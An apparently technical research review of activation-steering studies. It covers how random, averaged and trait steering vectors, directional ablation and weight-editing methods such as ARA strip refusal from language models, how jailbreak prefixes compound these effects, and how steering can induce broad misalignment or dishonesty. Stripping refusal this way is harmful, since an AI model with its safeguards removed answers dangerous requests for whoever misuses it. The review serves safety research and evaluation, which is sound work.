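The 30 most harmful features were hardly more aligned with the refusal direction than random vectors would be, so they do not seem to break safety simply by pointing against it. Their average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.027, where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, random vectors typically have cosines of about 0.016 in size with any fixed direction. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering interferes with refusal in some more complicated way.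 That is plausible, though the cosine only describes the vector at the point where it enters the stream, and later layers may turn it into something that does suppress refusal.

### Averaging the vectors that worked

Although single random vectors generalise poorly, combinations of them can generalise well. Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors on one harmful request, averaged 20 that made the model comply, and rescaled the average to length one. They applied the result to the other 99 requests and repeated the procedure 20 times for each model.

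In the first version of the study, the averaged vectors produced about four times as much harmful compliance as random ones. Compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3-7B and roughly doubled to 50.4% on Llama-3-70B, but averaging made the attack less effective on Qwen2.5-32B. An attacker needs only to add vectors and read the answers, so a service that lets customers supply their own steering vectors would be exposed even if it kept its weights secret.

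Why would averaging help? Suppose there is a direction u that promotes compliance, and each successful vector has a small cosine a with u but is otherwise random. Averaging n of these vectors cancels much of the random part and keeps the shared part. The cosine of the average with u is then about

a / √(a² + (1 − a²)/n)

With a = 0.03 and n = 20, this comes to 0.13, more than four times the original alignment. If this explanation is right, the successful vectors share a component too small to notice in any one of them. That would also weaken the argument from near-zero cosines, because a cosine of 0.03 looks like chance in a single vector but can still add up across 20. Comparing the averaged vectors with the refusal direction would be a more sensitive test.

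### Vectors for ordinary traits

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited vectors built to change specific traits. They used contrastive activation addition, a popular method that runs a model on pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the final answer letter. In one prompt the letter selects an answer that expresses the trait, and in the other it selects the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference in activations at that letter. The audit covered nine traits, including sycophancy, hallucination, openness and readiness to coordinate with other AI systems, in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

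The models received harmful requests from JailbreakBench in plain form and with two simple jailbreaks. One adds an instruction to begin the answer with a given cooperative sentence, and the other adds an instruction to avoid apologies and similar language. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible, and incomprehensible answers did not count towards the attack success rate.

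Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it, and a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. In the most dramatic example, Qwen 14B gave a harmful answer to 4% of requests without steering, 42% when steered towards "self-awareness", and 80% with the same steering plus a simple jailbreak.

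The 42% is not typical. Li and colleagues report that steering without a jailbreak usually moved the rate by less than 15 points, and on Qwen 14B the average shift across all traits and strengths was 3.3 points. With a jailbreak, increases often exceeded 30 points. For example, Qwen 14B refused a plain request for help with counterfeit money, both with and without sycophancy steering. When the request also dictated a cooperative opening for the reply, the unsteered model still refused, but the steered model complied.

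Unlike the features in *The Rogue Scalpel*, these vectors did overlap with the refusal direction, and the overlap predicted their effect. For each vector, Li and colleagues computed how fast attack success changed with steering strength m,

slope = [ASR(m = 1.5) − ASR(m = −1.5)] / 3

and compared it with the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. Vectors that pointed against refusal raised attack success and vectors that pointed along it lowered it. With the dictated opening, the cosine accounted for at least 85% of the variation in slope in every model except Qwen 3B, where there was no relationship. There were only nine vectors per model, but the pattern recurred under the other two conditions, and there Qwen 3B followed it too.

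Li and colleagues also argue that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. Within the Qwen family, the effect per unit of cosine grows steeply with model size under the jailbreaks. For plain requests it barely changes, at −22, −27, −20 and −29 for the 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B models. The formula doesn't normalize the vectors, so their lengths can differ between models, and part of the trend could come from longer vectors. I would not rely much on the scaling claim as it stands.

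### Removing the part that overlaps with refusal

A correlation between overlap and attack success could have another cause. Perhaps vectors that oppose refusal also make the model more agreeable, and the agreeableness does the damage. To separate the two, Li and colleagues removed the refusal-aligned part of each steering vector before adding it:

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

This resembles directional ablation, but it edits the steering vector and leaves the model's own refusal signal alone. The original vector v and the edited vector v⊥ differ only by a multiple of r, so if v⊥ disturbs safety less, the part along r must have contributed to the disturbance.

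It disturbed safety only slightly less. The table gives the average size of the shift in attack success, in percentage points, when the request told the model to begin its reply cooperatively. The last column averages the reduction across this condition, the other jailbreak, and plain requests.

| Model | Original vector | Refusal part removed | Average reduction, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
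| Qwen 3B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 11% |
| Llama 7B | 2.8 | 2.1 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.6 | 4.7 | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.5 | 11.2 | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 20.6 | 17.4 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 12.7 | 10.2 | 19% |

So 75% to 89% of the effect remained. The reduction is consistent enough across models to support the idea that overlap with refusal is a cause. However, removing any component also shortens the vector a little, so a control that removed an unrelated component of the same size would strengthen the evidence.

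Overlap with the measured refusal direction r predicts nearly all the variation between vectors, yet removing that overlap eliminates only a fifth of the effect. Both can be true if r is an imperfect estimate of r*, the direction that controls refusal. Vectors that oppose r* will tend to oppose r too, so the cosine with r predicts the damage. But removing the r part cancels, on average, only a share cos²θ of the push along r*, where θ is the angle between r and r*. A 20% reduction would correspond to cos θ of about 0.45, a fairly loose match. Li and colleagues offer two related explanations. Refusal may occupy several directions, of which they removed one, and later layers may recreate a refusal-suppressing component from what is left.

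### Steering against over-refusal

Some developers deliberately steer refusal, but only to stop aligned models from sometimes refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for reducing this over-refusal on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The main comparison used versions of the methods designed to keep the models refusing harmful requests.

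By the usual checks, the steering was a success. Nearly all the methods reduced over-refusal, general knowledge and arithmetic mostly held up, and most models stayed about as safe as before on plain harmful requests. The researchers then put known jailbreak prompts in front of the same harmful requests. These are the shares of safe answers to the jailbroken requests, according to the classifier Llama Guard 2:

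| Model | Before steering | After steering, range over five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55% | 25% to 36% |
| Qwen 7B | 60% | 42% to 55% |
| Llama 3B | 92% | 77% to 84% |
| Gemma 2B | 60% | 44% to 50% |

One of the five methods resembles the test in the previous section. It computes a direction for false refusals, removes the part that overlaps with the direction for true refusals, and ablates what remains. On Llama 8B, this lowered safety by only 3 points on plain harmful requests but by 25 points on jailbroken ones, so making a vector orthogonal to one estimate of the refusal direction evidently does not make it safe.

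A simple threshold model explains why steering looks harmless until someone adds a jailbreak. Suppose the language model refuses whenever its refusal signal r·h exceeds a threshold t. A plain harmful request might exceed the threshold by 5, and a disguised one by only 1. If steering lowers the signal by 2, the model still refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one. Goyal and Daumé found something like this in the activations of Qwen 7B, where jailbreak prompts moved harmful requests towards the region that harmless requests occupy. Xiong and colleagues describe the same effect for their helpfulness and JSON vectors, which moved harmful prompts towards benign-looking activations and shrank the safety margin.

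A steered model can pass a test on plain harmful requests and still have lost much of its resistance to attack, so developers also need to test it with jailbreaks.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Vectors can also spread misbehaviour from one area to others. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated topics too. An experimenter can capture the resulting change in activations as a vector with Wang and Shu's method, using the fine-tuned model as the teacher. If adding this vector makes the original model misbehave broadly, then one fixed shift in the activations is enough to produce the broad misbehaviour, even without the new weights.

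*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that steering in general can cause emergent misalignment. Jacob Dunefsky argues the same for vectors trained on a single example, in a 2025 post that Korznikov and colleagues cite. The finding extends the safety problem beyond refusal, since a model can give bad advice on an innocent question that it has no reason to refuse. But broad misbehaviour is harder to score than refusal, because a vector that makes a model worse at everything will also produce bad advice. Only answers that are coherent and consistently harmful would distinguish misalignment from incompetence.

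### Random against targeted vectors of equal length

A fair comparison between random and targeted vectors has to hold their length fixed, because a longer vector may break safety more often just by disturbing the model more. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They rescaled every perturbation to have the same mean and spread across its entries as the activation it was added to, which makes the two exactly the same length. One version of their attack uses random noise, and the other uses a gradient, which indicates how each entry of the activation affects the probability of a chosen harmful reply.

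They attacked each layer separately with 100 harmful requests and had a reasoning model judge the answers. These are the success rates at the most vulnerable layer:

| Model | Random | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 41% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 55% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 69% | 64% |

The direction of a vector clearly matters. In the two instruction-tuned models, a well-chosen direction beat a random one of the same length by 29 and 41 points. The averaged vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel* also outperformed random vectors of the same length.

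The success rates for random noise are still far above the 1% to 13% in *The Rogue Scalpel*. The studies used different requests, judges and ways of applying the noise, and Gu and colleagues picked the worst layer after seeing the results. Gu and colleagues also report that random noise succeeded in at least one layer on 89% and 96% of requests to the two instruction-tuned models, but this allows about 30 attempts per request. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 28 attempts would succeed 95% of the time.

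The printed formula for the gradient attack adds the gradient of the loss on the harmful reply, which should make that reply *less* likely. This may be a misprint. In a second test, Gu and colleagues replaced the harmful reply with a refusal and kept everything else the same, and the success rates at the worst layer fell to 28% for Qwen and 49% for Llama. Whichever sign they used, one of the two attacks was pushing the model towards safer text, and it still broke refusal on more than a quarter of the requests. Much of the effect at this strength must therefore come from the size of the perturbation. Gu and colleagues then trained models on such perturbations as a defence.

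### Fragile alignment or a damaged model

For trait vectors of moderate strength, the better explanation for the loss of safety is that alignment leaves a thin safety margin in particular directions, rather than that steering damages the model. If damage were the only cause, a vector and its opposite should both raise attack success. In the audit by Li and colleagues, traits that raised attack success under positive steering mostly lowered it under negative steering. Damage should also reduce general ability, yet Qwen 14B and 32B, which had some of the largest shifts in safety, moved by at most 3.2 and 1.5 points on MMLU. Llama 7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, and its attack success barely changed.

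The case is weaker for random vectors. The judge in *The Rogue Scalpel* excluded gibberish, but a model can still write fluently after noise has disrupted the information it needs to refuse, and at the steering strengths in the paper's first version, the noise was larger than the original activation. Testing arithmetic or factual recall under the same vectors would show whether refusal fails before other abilities do. If it does, safety training is unusually fragile, but if they all fail together, the noise is damaging the model in general.

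Disturbing a model doesn't always make it comply, though. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) splits a steering vector into a "sharp" part and a remainder. The sharp part lies along directions of high curvature, where the effect of a push changes fastest as the push grows. The paper then steers two chat models away from safety with the whole vector or one of its parts, all at the same strength setting, though the parts may differ in length. The remainder was the most effective jailbreak, with full or partial compliance on 80% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B and 40% to Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 68% and 33% for the whole vector. Under the sharp part, Qwen fully complied with only 2% of requests, and another 40% of its answers were partially compliant but incoherent. Llama refused all 100 requests, which made it safer than it had been without steering.

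## The same model before and after alignment training

Most of the attacks described so far start from a model that has already been aligned. They show that a vector can remove refusal, but not whether alignment training made this easier. Testing that requires steering a base model and the aligned model trained from it with the same kind of vector, and scoring both the same way. Comparing successive releases doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training, because a new release usually changes the pretraining as well.

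### Margin and sensitivity

A model can be hard to shift because it refuses firmly or because the vector has little effect on it. Suppose that a model refuses a request when an internal refusal score s exceeds a threshold t, and call the excess m = s − t the margin. Suppose also that a steering vector lowers the score by k for each unit of strength, and call k the model's sensitivity to that vector. At strength α the margin is m − kα, so the model stops refusing once α exceeds

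α* = m / k

Alignment training can raise both m and k. It raises m if harmful requests produce a higher score than before, and it raises k if refusal comes to depend more on a signal that a single vector can change. The second effect may occur when latent adversarial training concentrates refusal in fewer directions.

In an invented example, a base model has a refusal margin of m = 1 and each unit of steering lowers it by k = 0.2, so it takes 5 units to flip the model. After alignment, m = 4 and k = 1, so it takes 4. The aligned model refuses more firmly, but a weaker steering vector flips it. A jailbreak prompt that lowers the margin by 2 gets past the base model but leaves the aligned one with a margin of 2. The same training run can therefore make a model more robust to jailbreak prompts but easier to steer, and a benchmark of jailbreak prompts would measure only the improvement.

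Directional ablation has no strength to adjust, so it needs a different condition. The score is a sum, s = s_r + s_o, where s_r comes from the refusal direction and s_o from everything else. Ablation removes s_r, and the model still refuses if s_o is greater than t. If two models have the same margin, ablation can stop one from refusing but not the other, depending on how much of each model's score comes from the refusal direction.

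Base models also refuse much less often, which distorts the comparison. If a model already answers a request, its margin is negative and steering has no refusal to remove. Steering can lower the refusal rate by at most 21 percentage points in a base model that refuses 21% of harmful requests, but by up to 98 points in an aligned model that refuses 98%. Comparing the share of refusals that steering removes is fairer, and it would be fairer still to test only requests that both models refuse.

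Gu and colleagues' results with random and gradient-based vectors are consistent with this account. At the most vulnerable layer, random noise succeeded more often on the base models than on the instruction-tuned ones, while gradient-based vectors succeeded about equally often on the base and tuned Qwen models and more often on the tuned Llama than on its base model. A larger margin would protect the tuned models from noise, because very little of the noise lies along any particular direction, and higher sensitivity would help an attack aimed in the right direction. But base models may answer many harmful requests without any perturbation, which could account for much of their apparent weakness to noise.

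### Removing refusal from base and aligned models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran Arditi and colleagues' two-way test on models before and after alignment training. They ablated a refusal direction on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I can't".

The table gives the percentage of requests refused. "Own" means the direction computed on the model under test, and "base" means the direction computed on its base model.

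| Model | Harmful: untouched | Own ablated | Base ablated | Harmless: untouched | Own added | Base added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 21 | 17 | – | 1 | 59 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT (Tulu 3) | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B Chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

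SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The SFT model here comes from the Tulu 3 project. It starts from the same base model as Meta's Instruct model, but Meta did not build Instruct from it.

Ablating each model's own direction removed 99% of the Instruct model's refusals, 20% of the Tulu model's, and 19% of the base model's. The two aligned models share a base and had almost the same refusal rate before ablation, so the Instruct result alone is not strong evidence that alignment makes refusal easier to remove.

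When Du and colleagues ablated the Tulu direction from the Instruct model, refusals fell from 98% to 36%, a larger drop than in the Tulu model itself. A badly estimated direction therefore probably doesn't explain the Tulu result. In terms of the split score, the Tulu model, unlike the Instruct model, appears to have enough refusal outside this direction to stay above the threshold without it.

Du and colleagues suggest that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, may have reduced the Instruct model's internal tendency to refuse. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO, because the two models also differ in their training examples and in who trained them. It does suggest that how a model is trained matters more than whether it has been aligned.

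The base model's 19% is weak evidence. It represents a drop of four refusals in 100 requests, and the phrases counted as refusals include "I am not" and "I don't", which a rambling base model might write without refusing anything.

### Directions taken from the base model

Base models already contain some form of refusal mechanism, which alignment training may have strengthened instead of building a new one. Adding the base model's own refusal direction made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 59% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In a 2024 post, *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues had already extracted refusal directions from base models and found that a direction from an aligned model also works in its base model.

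Directions taken from the base model mostly fail to transfer to the aligned model. Ablating the base model's direction from Gemma-2-9B Instruct lowered refusal of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, while ablating the Instruct model's own direction lowered it to 0%. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, ablating the base direction lowered refusal by only 3 points. Du and colleagues also found very low cosine similarity between the base direction and the directions from both aligned Llama models.

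Some of the mismatch in Llama may come from how the directions were chosen. The selection procedure picked a different token position for each Llama model, and requests to the base model used a plainer format than the official chat template. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two Gemma directions came from the same layer and position.

In the same Llama models, Du and colleagues computed a direction separating true statements from false ones and used it to flip whether the model judged simple claims true or false, such as which country a city is in. The base model's direction worked as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own direction, with scores that never differed by more than 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. If training had rearranged the whole activation space, this transfer would have failed too, so the change must be more specific to refusal.

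Du and colleagues describe transfer as unsuccessful in Qwen-1.5-0.5B too, but this model is an exception for ablation. Their description is fair for addition, since the base direction induced refusal of only 27% of harmless requests, compared with 68% for the model's own direction. Ablating the base direction, however, cut refusal of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, a drop of 72 points, compared with 81 for the model's own direction. In this model, a direction that existed before alignment therefore accounts for most of the refusal that ablation can remove. The model has only half a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

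The Tulu model shows the opposite pattern. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but ablating that direction removed none of its refusals of harmful ones. A model that refuses when either of two signals is present would behave this way. Training may have added a second signal for refusal and left the first one working.

An attacker gains little from these results, because anyone with the aligned model's weights can compute a direction on that model directly. But the results limit what an experiment on a base model can reveal about its aligned version. A defender who found a refusal direction before alignment and monitored only that direction would have missed nearly all of the refusal signal in Llama Instruct and most of it in Gemma.

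### Truthfulness as a fairer comparison

Truth judgements avoid the shortage of refusals in base models, because a base model and an aligned one can both call a statement true or false. Du and colleagues measured how far a vector moved the answer relative to the room it had to move. If P is the average probability of "true" minus the average probability of "false", the effect on false statements is

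(P′ − P) / (1 − P)

where P′ is the value after steering. A result of 1 means that the vector turned every "false" into a fully confident "true". The measure for true statements works the same way in reverse.

Each model's own vector worked slightly better after training. Averaged over six test sets, the effect was 0.74 for the Llama base model, 0.80 for the Tulu model and 0.76 for Instruct. For Mistral-7B, it was about 0.06 higher in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and it increased on all six sets. These differences are small, and longer vectors could account for some of them because the researchers did not rescale the vectors to a common length, but alignment did not make these judgements much harder to flip.

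Reversing a model's one-word verdict about geography is very different from making it lie in conversation, though, and alignment training may protect honesty in conversation without protecting such verdicts.

### Honesty steering across the OLMo-3 stages

Researchers can't tell which part of training made the difference by comparing only the first and last models. They need the model from each stage, which the developer of the OLMo family released. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) tested seven OLMo-3 models, each with 7 billion parameters. After pretraining, the family splits into an Instruct branch, which includes explicit safety data, and a Think branch, which trains on written reasoning with checkable answers. Each branch goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

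The method trains a small adjustable change to the model's weights, so it is not a steering vector in the strict sense. One setting pushes the model towards honesty, and the opposite setting pushes it away. Training uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the words "honest" and "dishonest". The test uses 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values.

Clark scores steering by the answers that flip in the intended direction minus those that flip the wrong way, with a penalty for flips on unrelated questions such as arithmetic. A method that causes more wrong flips than right ones gets zero. The best score for any model was 43.9, for Gemma-3-12B. The OLMo-3 scores were far lower:

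| Stage | Instruct branch | Think branch |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (shared) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After SFT | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| After DPO | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Final model | 0.3 | 6.4 |

Clark reads the table as a sign that safety training makes a model harder to steer, while reasoning training keeps it steerable. He hypothesizes that safety training installs filters near the output that block a change of persona.

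The evidence for this is very weak. Across the study, scores typically varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 points. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 5, their difference has a standard deviation of about 7, so the fall from 1.8 to 0.3 is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The 6.1-point gap between the two final models is also less than one standard deviation. Scores close to zero probably vary less, since they can't go negative, but the stage results have no error bars. The method also often failed at default settings on models with more than 4 billion parameters, so a low score may only mean that the adapter trained badly.

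Even the base model's score of zero is ambiguous. Clark suggests that base models may score zero because they don't follow instructions well enough for the test. A model that can't do the task would get the same score as one that is immune to steering.

### Tool choice and the strength of the push

Experiments on tool calling have larger samples and show clearer differences, although they don't test safety. An agent must respond to a request by naming one tool from a list, such as a weather service or a calculator. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over a few example requests for each tool. To switch the model from tool a to tool b, they added a multiple of the difference between the two averages at the last token of the prompt.

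They tested all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools and counted a success only when the model wrote the target tool's full name. The last two columns include only cases in which the unsteered model chose the right tool, because base models make more mistakes before any steering.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Base, right tool before | Tuned, right tool before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27% | 56% | 26% | 58% |
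| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 78% | 62% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 60% | 46% | 60% |

In the 210-pair tests, steering always worked better on the tuned model than on its base version, and the base models' mistakes don't explain the gap. The gap was smallest in the 27-billion-parameter model. It disappeared or reversed in some tests on realistic airline and shop assistant tools. With the airline tools, for example, steering succeeded 97% of the time on the Gemma 27B base model and 77% on the tuned version. These tests are less reliable because each had only 30 pairs and counted a match on the first part of a tool's name as a success.

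Wu and colleagues also varied the steering strength on Gemma 3 4B, using 20 pairs of tools. These are the shares of successful switches:

| Strength α | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 30% | 55% | 80% | 75% | 65% |
| Instruction-tuned | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this table, which model is easier to shift depends on the steering strength, α. At α = 0.5, steering shifted the base model on 30% of pairs and the tuned model on none. At 0.7, it shifted the tuned model on nearly all of them. A study that tested only one strength could have reported either result as a general finding.

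The margin model helps to explain the sharp jump. Let ā and b̄ be the average activations for the two tools. If a request starts at ā, steering moves it to (1 − α)ā + αb̄. Now suppose that the model's preference for tool a over tool b is m at ā and −m′ at b̄, and that it changes evenly in between. The preference drops by m + m′ over the full distance, so this is the sensitivity k, and the switch happens at

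α* = m / (m + m′)

If the model prefers each tool equally strongly on that tool's own requests, m and m′ are equal and α* is 0.5. For tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues estimate that the success rate passes 50% at strengths between 0.50 and 0.61, close to this prediction.

Doubling both m and m′ leaves α* unchanged, so training could make a model twice as firm about every choice without changing a strength measured as a fraction of the distance between the two averages. The same problem affects refusal when an experimenter subtracts the raw difference between the harmful and harmless averages, because one unit of α becomes a longer vector if training moves those averages further apart. To compare a base model with an aligned one, experimenters should also report the strength relative to the size of a typical activation, as Korznikov and colleagues did for random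 vectors.

The base model's curve rises slowly and never reaches 100%. At α = 1, steering puts the activation near the target tool's average, but a base model often fails to name the right tool even from there. Steering can't make an unreliable model choose reliably, and the unsteered Gemma 4B base model named the requested tool in only two thirds of cases on the 15-tool list. Refusal shows a similar pattern. Adding the refusal direction made the Llama base model refuse 59% of harmless requests and made its two aligned versions refuse all of them.

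Training also seems to strengthen the link between the internal signal and the output. On another benchmark, Wu and colleagues could identify the correct tool from the Gemma 4B base model's activations 75% of the time, but the model wrote that tool only 3% of the time. After tuning, they could identify it about as often (74%), but the model wrote it 92% of the time. At the layer they steered, the steering directions in tuned models also aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times more closely with the direction that raises the target word's probability, which would give a higher k.

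The 75% has a simpler possible explanation. A small text encoder given only the request identified the tool 81% of the time, so the base model's activations may contain just the topic of the request, and no tool choice for training to connect to the output.

### Vectors that carry an instruction

The tool-calling comparison steers each model with vectors from its own activations, so a base model could score badly either because it responds weakly to steering or because its vectors are poor. Experiments that move vectors between models can distinguish these explanations. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used vectors that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital. They ran a model on written instructions for the task, selected the 20 attention heads that contributed most to correct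 answers, and summed those heads' average outputs into one vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task on a question with no instruction.

Across about 50 simple tasks, the vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, and they worked substantially better in post-trained models than in base models. Davidson and colleagues also measured the effect at four training stages of OLMo-2-7B. Accuracy under steering rose after SFT and again after DPO, but changed little after the final stage, reinforcement learning.

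Adding vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models raised accuracy almost to the post-trained level in three base models, although the smaller Llama-3.2 models gained nothing or got slightly worse. Those three base models could therefore already respond strongly to steering but lacked a good vector of their own. In the margin model, k depends on both the model and the vector, so a low success rate with a model's own vector doesn't prove that the model is insensitive to steering.

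Refusal may work the same way, because Kissane and colleagues found that an aligned model's refusal direction also steers refusal in its base model. A fair test of whether alignment raises sensitivity would apply the same vectors, including some computed on the aligned model, to both models at the same relative length.

In the two OLMo studies, DPO made instruction vectors more effective in OLMo-2 but coincided with lower honesty-steering scores in OLMo-3. One possible reason is that preference training rewards following instructions and penalises dishonesty, so it strengthens steering toward instruction-following and resists steering toward dishonesty. If so, how well a vector for a benign skill works is a poor guide to how well a vector that opposes safety training will work. But the OLMo-3 differences are so uncertain that there may be no conflict to explain. The instruction-vector result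 is also limited, because Davidson and colleagues used short, simple tasks and ran each condition with only one random seed.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A language model writes an answer token by token and can change course partway through, but the margin model treats the answer as a single decision. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five chat models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B received a question about calculating probability while a vector steered it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability while the steering was still on.

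Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of nearly 4,900 steered responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The rate was below 1% in the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. The models never restarted in 7,892 responses without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed any response that drifted back to the question gradually.

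Steering seems to trigger a restart mainly through the text it produces. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the opening of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than a steered model did. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about half under steering. So the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector to restart an off-topic answer.

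It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. On a relevance scale, steered continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction, which was the same length as that passage. The correction may provide better context, or it may engage some internal process that counteracts the vector.

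This offers little protection against an attack on refusal. If the same 3.8% of successful attacks ended in recovery, a 90% success rate would fall to about 87%. The real effect could be smaller, because a harmful answer to a harmful question is on topic and so leaves the model no off-topic text to detect. A vector that suppresses refusal may also suppress the signal that would make the model stop. Even if the model recovers halfway through, the user can still read the first half of the harmful answer. McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards harmful content as an open question.

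Recovery also depends on steering strength. It was most common just below the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for quality. Stronger steering produced repetitive text and fewer recoveries. An attacker who wants a useful answer would avoid very strong steering, so recovery may occur at some of the strengths an attacker would use.

A defender can make restarts more common by adding an instruction to stop and return to the topic, which raised the rate of successful recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B from 3.8% to 14.8%. Someone with access to the activations can make restarts less common by setting 26 sparse-autoencoder features to zero, which lowered the rate to 2.8%. Setting random features to zero did not lower it.

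All five models had already gone through instruction tuning, so we can't tell from these results whether alignment creates the ability to recover. In the closest thing to a before-and-after test, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction. The more of these examples the training included, the more often the steered model restarted its answer, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

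## Older and newer releases compared

If developers have become better at building refusal into their models, the same attack should leave more refusal in a new release than in an old one. The developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), a recent method for removing refusal from a model's weights, says that ordinary directional ablation still works on older models but often fails on the latest ones, which need ARA. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer releases and found clear support for it in only one. The comparison shows whether refusal is harder to remove from newer open models in practice, whatever the cause.

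### Equal effort and a limit on damage

The models in four of the pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.8, Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, and two versions of Mistral Small. The fifth pair is smaller, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B. In each pair, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

The study edited every model with two kinds of method. Direction-based methods compute one or a few refusal directions and remove them from the weights. For each matrix it edits, ARA searches for a change that makes the outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, while keeping the outputs for harmless requests the same. Because ARA doesn't rely on computing a direction, it could remove refusal that is spread over many directions.

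Each method got 100 trials per model. The study then picked the trial with the fewest refusals among those that stayed within a cap on divergence from the original model. If P(i) is the probability that the original model begins its reply with token i, and Q(i) is the edited model's probability, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

averaged over 100 harmless prompts. It is zero if the edit changes nothing, and the cap was 0.1. For example, if the original model begins with one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the edit changes this to 72% and 28%, the divergence is 0.098, just inside the cap.

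Without a cap on divergence, the comparison would not distinguish a model whose refusals are easy to remove from one that the edit has badly damaged. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) ran one tool on eight models with no common cap. DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B each still refused 16 of 100 harmful requests afterwards, but the divergence was 0.043 for DeepSeek and 0.317 for Mistral, so the edit had changed Mistral's replies to harmless prompts far more.

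The cap is a crude control because it covers only the first token. In Young's comparison, Yi-1.5-9B lost 19 percentage points on school mathematics at a divergence of 0.248, while Mistral-7B lost almost nothing at 0.317. In the five-pair study, first-token divergence had practically no correlation with changes in capability (−0.03), but divergence over whole answers correlated more strongly (−0.48).

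### Results for the five pairs

The test set contained 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used, of which 772 came from public benchmarks and 200 were requests for malicious code. WildGuard, a model trained to moderate the output of other models, classified each response as a refusal or not. The last two columns give the newer model's refusal rate after editing minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based figure is an average over three methods, or four for the small pair.

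| Pair | Refusal before editing, older → newer | Direction-based edits | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.8% → 89.9% | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | 88.3% → 89.3% | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | 83.2% → 84.1% | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | 55.7% → 73.6% | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen | 72.1% → 88.5% | +17.3 | +14.2 |

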